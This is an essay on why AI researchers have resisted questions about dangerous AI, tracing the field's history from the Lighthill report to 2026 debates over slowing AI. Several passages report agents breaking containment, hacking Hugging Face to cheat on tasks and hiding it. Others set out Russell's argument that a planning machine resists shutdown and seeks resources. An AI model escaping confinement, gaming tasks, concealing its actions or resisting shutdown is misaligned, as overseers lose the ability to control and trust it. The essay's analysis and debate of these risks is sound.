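# Why AI researchers resist questions about dangerous AI, and whether warnings put its benefits at risk

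## Strong AI, narrow AI and a field wary of big claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Almost since the field began, some people have asked whether such machines could become dangerous, and many AI researchers have disliked the question. Some call it unscientific, some fear that the answer will deprive the public of useful technology, and some think the subject draws attention away from harm AI already does. Their critics reply that people who cannot rule out a grave harm have a duty to explain it to everyone else.

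The dislike became public in February 2016, when Nick Bostrom spoke at the Phoenix conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written a book about machines that surpass human beings. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who sat on a panel at the same conference, described the aftermath in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Some researchers complained on social media that the talk gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others asked for open minds, though Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. Most shrugged and went back to work. The history of the field partly explains why the critics objected to the talk taking place at all, when scientists routinely sit through talks they think are wrong.

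### What the terms mean

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as reading medical scans or driving a car. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow because it could only play chess. Strong AI, or general AI, can do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

Philosophers cause some confusion by using "strong AI" in an older sense, to mean a machine with a real mind. John Searle's "Chinese room" is the usual introduction to the debate over whether a machine could have one. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a very detailed manual, and passes out written answers so good that people outside believe someone inside understands the language. The puzzle is whether anyone does. The dispute about danger doesn't depend on the answer, because a machine could do most people's jobs, or a great deal of damage, whether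 or not it understands anything in Searle's sense.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The usual argument for expecting it is based on recursive self-improvement. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI system that does it better than people could design a better system, which could then design an even better one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. This definition includes a future in which everyone survives but nobody can ever again overrule the machines.

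### The promises and the winters

The founders of AI promised a great deal. In 1957 two of them, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, wrote a speech on the future of computing, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. Simon delivered it and predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, which is a good description of strong AI. He had little evidence and partly admitted it, saying that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter A from a round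 figure, another could find proofs in mathematics, and a third played a fair game of checkers.

Computers took forty years to win the chess title. The main obstacle was what mathematicians call the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step must consider a hundred two-step plans, a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. Methods that looked brilliant on toy problems therefore failed on real ones, and faster computers could plan only a step or two further ahead.

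Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for a personal view of AI. He spent two months reading and writing letters, and his survey opens Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). One section is headed "Past disappointments". Lighthill concluded that AI programs succeeded when their makers built in a large quantity of detailed knowledge about one problem and failed when their makers aimed at generality, which was in effect a judgment for narrow AI and against strong AI. His example of a specialised success was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

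One passage in Lighthill's report bears directly on the quarrel over Bostrom. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 about the prospect of an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and of machines that might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill treated these forecasts as evidence that the field still could not judge its own prospects, rather than as a danger to investigate, and told his readers to compare them with how earlier forecasts had turned out. So in 1973, in a report commissioned by a funding body, talk of superhuman machines already counted against the people who engaged in it.

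John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied indignantly in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". Lighthill had praised a conventional system that landed aircraft better than people do. McCarthy pointed out that it had radio signals and a clear, straight runway to work with, and that a dirt strip with cows on it would be a different problem. He also had a £250 bet that chess programs would pass the level of an "experienced amateur" by 1978. But he conceded that inventors of general schemes had published wrong predictions about what computers would do and when. He wrote that it would be a great relief to everyone else if these inventors put their hopes in "a more guarded form".

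An AI winter is a period when AI's funding and reputation collapse after its promises fail. Popular histories usually date the first one from the Lighthill report, but the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field was growing. Membership of the main American special-interest group for AI nearly tripled, from 1,241 when the report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, partly because Congress had barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a military purpose. But people at those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people came to remember their bad decade as the whole field's. I find his numbers persuasive about the size of the field, but less so about its morale, which membership figures don't measure.

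Nobody disputes that the second AI winter happened. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference, held in the middle of a boom. The Yale researcher Drew McDermott opened it by describing a worst case in which the big government projects collapse, the startups fail, funding dries up and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The boom was based on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC boasted that its own systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, and few other companies could afford that. The Pentagon's research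 agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

Many people who worked on machine learning, in which computers learn from data to make predictions, stopped calling themselves AI researchers, as Conitzer noted in Prospect. Shame was only part of the reason. Haigh argues that the field had by then defined AI as the manipulation of symbols by logical rules, which excluded people who worked on neural networks, whatever they preferred to call themselves. Those who kept the name often retreated to narrow technical problems, and some of their work soon proved useful. Automated planning and scheduling, for instance, was used for the Hubble Space Telescope.

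Conitzer traces much of the field's reluctance to discuss superintelligence to this history. Researchers suffered in the winters for promising too much. Bostrom was promising nothing, but anyone who warns that machines may overpower people is also saying that machines will become extraordinarily able, and that claim had embarrassed the field since 1957. Researchers less often mention that sceptics were sometimes wrong too. Lighthill thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, but phones now recognise both.

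### Warnings since 1960

Warnings about AI are nearly as old as the promises made for it. In May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. He argued that machines that learn may develop strategies nobody foresaw, at a pace that baffles their programmers. If the rules for victory in a machine's war game differ from what a country actually wants, he wrote, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

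Five years later the statistician I. J. Good set out the argument from recursive self-improvement and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the extracts on the website organism.earth, Good holds that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it is not quite right to list him among the prophets of doom, as people often do. He says such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The longer quotation on the reading site Bookmate includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

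Public fears in the following decades were more about jobs and surveillance. At the 1984 panel, Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, told the researchers that such fears were as strong as the inflated hopes they had come to discuss. McDermott and colleagues report that he advised them to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He reasoned that physicists were expected to worry about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so AI people could reasonably worry about the human effects of AI.

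Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the older fear in 2014. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates gave similar warnings, and in January 2015 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The letter was mild in tone and mentioned ending disease and poverty as well as "pitfalls". Its more than 150 original signatories included Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher who thought that one-sided press coverage of the risks was maligning the field. Even so, Conitzer wrote in 2016 that the concerns came mostly from outside the core AI community.

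In May 2023, hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are the two most cited computer scientists, and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept short because the signatories thought it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and wanted to make it easier.

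By September 2026, the warnings were coming from inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the pace at which the best models improve, and that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Only days earlier, current and former lab staff had spoken of human extinction.

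Strong AI is also a much less remote idea than it was in Phoenix. As late as 2020, Conversable Economist judged that machines remained "a considerable distance" from the range of abilities Simon had foretold. The leading models of late 2026 have covered much of that distance. A single system can write software, prove theorems, translate and hold a conversation, and companies use such systems as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. That supervision is sometimes inadequate. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed what they were doing. Martin counts that incident among the reasons the debate reached the wider public. The labs' leaders now fear that AI is close to improving itself without human oversight, the step on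 which Good's argument depended.

### Three groups under one name

The term "AI researchers" covers people with quite different work and incentives. Academics teach, publish and compete for grants, and most of those who remember the AI winters are among them. Capability researchers at frontier labs work to make each model more capable than the last. Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control and how to detect when they are not. Some work at the same labs, and others work at universities or non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety.

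These groups overlap. People move between universities and labs, and plenty of safety work also makes models more useful. A person's group doesn't determine their views, either. The signatories of 2023 included Bengio and other professors, but also David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to create the Go-playing program AlphaGo and OpenAI's GPT models, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out. Still, the complaints in Phoenix came from people at a scientific conference, while the warnings of September 2026 came mainly from company heads and safety staff. Some individuals did change their minds, but a good part of the difference between the complaints and the warnings is that different people were speaking.

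## The reasons researchers give for not answering

The researchers who objected to Bostrom's talk, and the many who agree with them, give three reasons for disliking the question of dangerous AI. Some think nobody can answer it scientifically, some think it is too early to ask, and some think anyone who asks has misunderstood what AI is. One person can hold all three views, but they don't combine well. Several researchers who called the question meaningless also said the danger was negligible, which they couldn't know if nobody can tell whether AI will become dangerous.

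### Whether anyone can answer it

Conitzer explained in Prospect why the question seems unscientific to people in the field. AI researchers earn their colleagues' respect mainly through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem. Other researchers can test whether the algorithm is better, but they can't test a claim about the machines of 2100. To show how hard such a forecast is, Conitzer pointed out that going equally far back leads to a time before 1936, when Alan Turing published the paper that laid the theoretical foundation of computer science. Much shorter forecasts have failed too. Most AI researchers dismissed the line of work that led to deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from data, until the few people who stuck with it began to get impressive results.

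On a panel after Bostrom's talk, Etzioni, who then directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said the talk had been blissfully devoid of any data. The audience laughed in support. Etzioni also acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem, which somewhat weakens his criticism, since no speaker could have measured machines that didn't exist. The audience could still reasonably think that a scientific conference was the wrong place for such a talk.

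Conitzer saw the same reluctance on his own panel. The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked the panelists whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, all else being equal. Nobody answered. Conitzer suspected that they were uncomfortable because they didn't know how to approach the question.

Alexander Kruel had run into this reluctance some years earlier. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates his project to 2011–2013. Kruel emailed AI researchers a short list of questions and published the replies on LessWrong, an online forum. He asked by what year they thought the chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. He also asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, and how quickly a human-level machine might make itself vastly more intelligent than people.

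In one early batch, eleven researchers either declined to answer or didn't want their answers published under their names. One described themselves as a roboticist "and not a futurist". Another thought that any simple answer would mislead and that an honest one would take a short essay. A third thought the subject was best left to science fiction writers. Other reasons had less to do with science. One researcher's new employer didn't allow staff to take part, and another researcher was uncomfortable answering publicly. One who claimed not to know added that they might say more in private, in a bar. Some of these researchers evidently had opinions they preferred not to publish.

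Those who did answer were often very confident. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, rejected the idea of "human-level intelligence" because he thought intelligence had too many components to measure on a single scale. He then put the probability of extinction from badly built AI at zero. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland said one in a thousand. Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, said one in ten thousand for this century, although he also gave a 90% chance that a machine able to do most human jobs would improve itself to a superhuman level within five years. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general AI, thought it made no sense to give a probability unless the word was used in a non-mathematical sense.

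Wang's refusal is at least consistent, whereas Hayes gave the most confident forecast possible about something he had just called meaningless. He is right that intelligence has many components, but that doesn't support a forecast of zero. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answers a similar argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

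In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. Not every researcher believes they will, and Dietterich thought almost any answer given on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. Her overall estimate of the risk from these machines is 2%, but her answer to the survey is 20%, and a journalist who leaves out the assumption will report the larger figure.

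Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism or specifying what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive. He also thought this vagueness hid more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't respond because she doesn't answer most emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied to the critics that researchers' views of existential risk deserved at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

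The wording of questions had caused trouble before. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, they avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they expected it to generate resistance. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) explains that they avoided even the term "artificial intelligence". They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he or she couldn't say what a typical human was.

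The best evidence against trusting these forecasts comes from the people who collect them. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Grace and her colleagues asked different researchers for the same forecast in two ways. They asked some when there would be an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 40 years. They asked others how likely such machines were within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%, though consistent answers would have given about 50%.

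The gap grew when respondents answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations. The median date for an even chance of full automation moved to 90 years away. For the chance within 20 years, the two wordings gave 10% and 0.01%, a thousandfold difference. The medians also put full automation of jobs fifty years later than machines that can do every task, which is inconsistent because a machine that can do every task can do every job.

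This objection still holds after the progress of 2025 and 2026. AI systems have become far more capable, but nobody has gained practice at estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a change of wording can shift a forecast of ordinary automation by a factor of a thousand, a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction is better read as a rough sign of how seriously they take the danger than as a measurement of it.

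Doubts about the numbers aren't a reason to drop the subject, and Dietterich still asked for funded research to assess each risk and benefit carefully. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly suggests that people stop trying to predict catastrophe directly and ask about better-defined events that could lead to it in sequence. One might ask, for example, whether AI systems will be able to copy themselves to outside computers, whether any will do so against instructions, and whether their operators would notice. Such a sequence at least gives van Erven the mechanism he found missing. Multiplying several shaky guesses together still wouldn't give a reliable overall probability, but researchers can investigate the first steps in a laboratory.

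Researchers now have some evidence about those first steps, which they lacked when Etzioni made his joke. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a contained environment, which showed how capable systems can behave when confinement keeps them from a good result. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares people who dismiss the danger to people who deny climate change, but he concedes that the evidence on superintelligence is weaker, since nobody can run safety tests on a system that doesn't exist. Superintelligence still doesn't exist, but researchers can now test systems much closer to it than any available in 2016.

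### Whether it is too early to ask

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel to consider the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, it had 25 members, including Dietterich, Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who all later took the sceptical side in the public debate. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

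The organisers chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism, but Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists who had met there earlier needed to act urgently because they had suddenly gained the ability to modify genes, and they met during a moratorium on the research. AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which its own scientists found slow and somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It proposed telling people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

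Horvitz and Selman's interim report mentions a rationale for this comfort but doesn't explain it. Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", partly so that technical work could establish how likely one was. It is odd to propose reassuring the public about the probability of an event that some panelists thought needed a better definition. The panel also supported research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which would help whether or not an explosion was likely.

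The panel was more willing to prepare for computer crime. Its members could imagine malicious software that would learn about people over a long period and then secretly harm them. They knew of no such software, but they recommended work on defences "in advance of evidence" that criminals were trying to build it. So they were willing to prepare for a danger nobody had yet observed if they found it plausible, and their judgment of plausibility relied heavily on the slow pace of AI progress.

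Progress in AI soon sped up. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Bart Selman recalls that the panel had seen no great urgency and had considered the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Since then, he reports, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that relied on another system to supply information about the surroundings. Once such systems existed, robots could use those methods. The core ideas behind the new neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more computing power and data to work. Selman says the field hadn't anticipated this.

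One of the anonymous researchers who replied to Kruel had believed that the field was stuck and needed a conceptual breakthrough by someone comparable to Newton or Einstein. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had wondered about the danger for years and was surprised that so few people were concerned, but he wasn't worried either because building AI looked so difficult.

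Ng gave the best-known version of this attitude when he compared worry about superintelligence to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The line makes a serious argument, though people often quote it as a joke about how far off the problem is. Nobody knows how a city on Mars would work, so time spent writing a population policy for it today would probably be wasted. Safety research on unknown machines could be wasted for the same reason. Wang offered Kruel a similar comparison: what if somebody had asked the Wright brothers to work out how to make an aeroplane provably safe before they tried to build one? The history of AI gives the argument some support. A researcher who set out in 2009 to make the leading methods of the day safe could easily have chosen methods that deep learning was about to replace.

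Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on how far away the danger is, which is all that Ng's comparison covers. If dangerous machines are fifty years away, people can wait thirty years to start safety work that takes twenty, but they are already ten years late for work that takes sixty. Russell gives the example of a large asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start building a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thinks that Ng's comparison is false, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

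Russell's asteroid comparison is weaker than it looks, because astronomers can calculate an orbit but no one can do the equivalent for superintelligence. Conitzer, writing in Prospect three years before Russell used the comparison, had already contrasted AI with asteroid strikes, which scientists can forecast over long periods. Russell's example does show that distance in time alone is a bad reason to wait. Whether to start now depends on what else the researchers could be doing and whether early work would apply to the machines eventually built. But uncertainty about the date doesn't favour delay, because the danger may also come early.

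Some researchers went further than Ng and suggested that superhuman AI would never arrive. Russell quotes *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a large group of AI experts, as saying that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. He likens this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He can't see what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspects that the experts were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

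The progress of 2025 and 2026 has weakened this reason more than any other. In 2016 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave machines no chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job within ten years, and a 1% chance within twenty. Those ten years have passed, and the heads of the leading labs fear that AI will soon be doing that job unsupervised. People can still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will. But general-purpose systems are already in use, so safety researchers no longer have to guess what kind of machine to study. The reasonable part of Ng's argument, that safety work should fit real machines, now supports doing that work.

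### Whether it rests on a misunderstanding

Many AI researchers believe that people worry because they don't know what AI is. The computer scientist Michael Littman called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic (quoted in Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). He was replying to the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates, none of whom had trained in AI. Russell answers that ignorance can't explain why Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had similar concerns.

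In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of people's concern about future AI came from misunderstandings, and which misunderstandings were most important. Of the 118 who answered, 74 described at least one. The most common complaint, from 13 people, was that the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 11 objected to the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them. Ten said that people overrate what current systems can do, and nine said that people underestimate the difficulty of getting from narrow tasks to open-ended ones. Seven blamed fiction for the misunderstandings. Only two thought that the public overestimates the distance to strong AI.

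Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, suspected that the complaints about distance, current systems and open-ended tasks all expressed one view. On this view, current AI could do a few things brilliantly but often failed when the task changed slightly, so an AI that could live a successful life even as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. Grace thought that if machine-learning researchers disagreed with her about the state of their field, they were probably right, and she concluded that general AI was further off than she had supposed. In hindsight she looks too modest, because the description that fitted the systems of 2017 doesn't fit the general-purpose models of late 2026.

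Grace also thought that the researchers might have misread the people they were correcting. She had the impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades ahead. So when they meet someone who is worried, they conclude that this person expects dangerous machines soon, and they explain that such machines are a long way off. But a person can agree about the date and still want to start preparing. The two sides then disagree about how much warning a society needs, which a better understanding of neural networks won't settle. Grace admitted that her question had also invited confusion, since "people's concerns" covered both Russell's technical argument and newspaper stories about killer robots.

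Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, made the most substantial charge of misunderstanding. He argued that people want to survive, control resources and influence others because evolution gave them those drives, and that nobody needs to build such drives into a machine. Hayes had told Kruel much the same, and asked him to imagine an unworldly scientist who answers any question people ask and has no wish to change the world.

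Russell replies that a machine can acquire such drives without anyone building them in. A machine that has an objective and can plan will compare its possible plans by predicting how each will turn out. It fails to reach the objective in most of the plans where somebody switches it off, so it prefers plans where nobody does. It doesn't need to fear death to reason this way, and the reasoning is the same whether the objective is curing a disease or computing digits of pi. Self-preservation becomes a subgoal, which the machine pursues because it helps achieve the objective. Money, computing power and influence also help with a great many objectives, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire them too. Russell gives the same answer to those who say that people can always switch the machine off. A superintelligent machine would have thought of that, he argues, so their claim is like saying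 that people can beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

LeCun had an answer to this argument, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. In the standard example, a robot sent to fetch coffee destroys everything in its path and works out how to stop anyone from turning it off. LeCun wrote that the engineers who built it would have to be extremely talented yet too stupid and careless to include obvious safeguards. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing trouble. Russell accepts that it might understand this, but says that it wouldn't care unless its objective gave it a reason to. He points out that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

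LeCun and Russell therefore disagree mainly about engineering. LeCun expects competent people to write the necessary limits into the objective, while Russell doubts that anyone can write down everything people care about completely and correctly. There is now a little evidence on this from OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their contained environment, hacked Hugging Face and concealed it in order to appear to succeed at their tasks. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI gave them a desire to escape or to hide what they were doing. Their makers were talented and had taken the obvious precaution of containing them. The episode counts against the claim that machines will pursue only what people deliberately build into them. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation, because the agents were cheating on a task rather than resisting a shutdown. Current models also learn from vast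 amounts of human writing, so they may pick up some human motives by imitation, which neither man's argument covers.

Sceptics can accept everything Russell says about subgoals and still have grounds for thinking a catastrophe is unlikely. A driver who wants to be sure of a parking space could buy the whole street, but would normally just leave home earlier. For a machine with a modest objective, seizing power may likewise be far more trouble than it is worth. How often this is true depends on what people ask machines to do, how capable the machines become, and how easily their operators can catch and correct them.

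## The case that warnings put useful AI at risk

A researcher can believe that superintelligence is possible, and even that it is dangerous, and still wish people would talk about it less. This complaint is about the effect that warnings have on the people who hear them. It has four steps:

1. Narrow AI already saves lives and money, and it could save far more.
2. Warnings about strong AI frighten the public, investors and lawmakers, who don't distinguish it from narrow AI.
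3. These frightened people delay useful AI, refuse to pay for it or ban it.
4. The warnings therefore do harm, even when the people who give them mean well.

The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that the harm warnings cause outweighs any good they do by preventing something worse.

### The benefits at stake

Etzioni complained in 2016 that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute, where Etzioni worked, in 2014 to focus on AI's potential benefits. Allen also wanted to counter claims from Hollywood, and even from other researchers, that AI could menace humanity. Etzioni told Inverse that he thought preventable medical error was the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals.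 He hoped that successors to Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for research papers, would understand medical studies well enough to help doctors avoid fatal mistakes.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was harsher in July 2017, calling people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" "pretty irresponsible" (World Economic Forum, 2017). He expected AI to drive cars more safely than people do, and said it was already helping to diagnose illness and match patients with drugs. Russell quotes him from a public quarrel with Musk: "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars". Musk was a strange target for this remark, because his company Tesla was then among the leaders in self-driving cars.

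Many ordinary researchers share the frustration. Conitzer wrote in Prospect that he and many of his colleagues want to reduce road deaths and improve education and healthcare, and are tired of seeing every other news article about AI illustrated with a picture from *The Terminator*. He also reported that Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, spoke at the end of Bostrom's talk in Phoenix. Vardi likened the debate over AI to responding to Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA by discussing only ways to abuse it.

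Conitzer called this an excellent point but thought that, while some present fears will turn out to be unfounded, there are surely also risks that nobody yet appreciates. The history of biology supports both parts of his answer. A debate about genetic engineering in 1953 would have been guesswork, since biologists couldn't yet modify genes. Once they could, they met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards, and their field flourished afterwards. Vardi's phrase "all the discussion" also describes the newspapers better than the conference he was attending, where most papers reported technical progress.

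### Money, laws, public trust and recruits

Supporters of the argument describe several ways a warning could do damage, including by reducing funding for research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used to give an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early 19th century. ITIF (2015) said that modern Luddites use bad ideas instead of sledgehammers. "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won that year's public vote with 27%, ahead of nine other nominees. In the announcement by ITIF (2016), its president Robert Atkinson said that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and would probably erode support for research.

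Atkinson accepted that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested more in AI than Musk, but he blamed them for encouraging Luddites. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* recalls that the main winners a year earlier were the states that barred Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers, and says the award "was dumb when it started". Some of the other 2015 nominees had stopped the use of a technology, such as Ohio and other states that had banned red-light cameras. The announcement mentions no AI project that the alarmists had stopped, only progress that panic "could forestall".

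Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the company whose chips run most of the leading AI systems, makes a similar complaint about investment. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "90% of the messaging" is about pessimism and the end of the world, and that this scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Anthropic's recent history doesn't fit this view well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company with a warning that AI firms were gambling with people's lives, and senior colleagues publicly supported him. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. A threat to the sale came from David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and is a prominent critic of what he and others call "doomers", people who expect catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the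 Pentagon rejects it*, Sacks wrote that the sale must wait until someone could investigate Coxon's claims.

Researchers also have a smaller worry about money. During the Phoenix conference, somebody at another scientific meeting proposed spending a tenth of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer expected that colleagues short of funds might not welcome the idea. A warning can therefore cost a laboratory money even if total spending on AI doesn't fall.

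The best-known argument about regulation comes from AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a seventeen-member panel that included Etzioni and Brooks. It predicted that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or "drive it underground", and so hold up work on making it safe. A closing chapter, *Guidelines for the Future*, warned that scare-mongering "could fuel opposition to technologies that could benefit everyone", and said that regulation that stifled innovation or drove it abroad would be just as counterproductive.

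The panel didn't oppose regulation as such. It cited a study of privacy law which found that strict, detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France had led companies to focus on avoiding fines. Germany and the United States had set vaguer goals but demanded transparency and enforced the law seriously, and companies there did more to protect privacy. The panel also wanted more technical experts in government. It argued that officials who don't understand AI may block a promising application, or may believe whatever a company tells them and approve a bad one. Both mistakes come from ignorance, so the panel's reasoning supports telling officials more about AI, including its dangers.

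Atkinson (2016) wanted much less caution. In *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*, he asked governments to assume that AI will be fundamentally good and to deal with risks "if and when they arise". He thought slower development would mean enormous losses in income, health and environmental progress. Yet he expected AI to raise productivity growth only modestly, and wrote that people would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich". Those claims can both be true, because modest growth adds up over decades. But waiting for a risk to arise makes sense only if people can still respond when it does, and an existential risk, by definition, may leave them unable to.

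American officials now make the same case with China in mind. In January 2026, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race through pessimism (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the industry to slow down, and Trump dismissed the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump then wrote of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). The same day, he and Huang rejected the doomers together in an on-stage call (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction to Coxon's warning a "doom loop".

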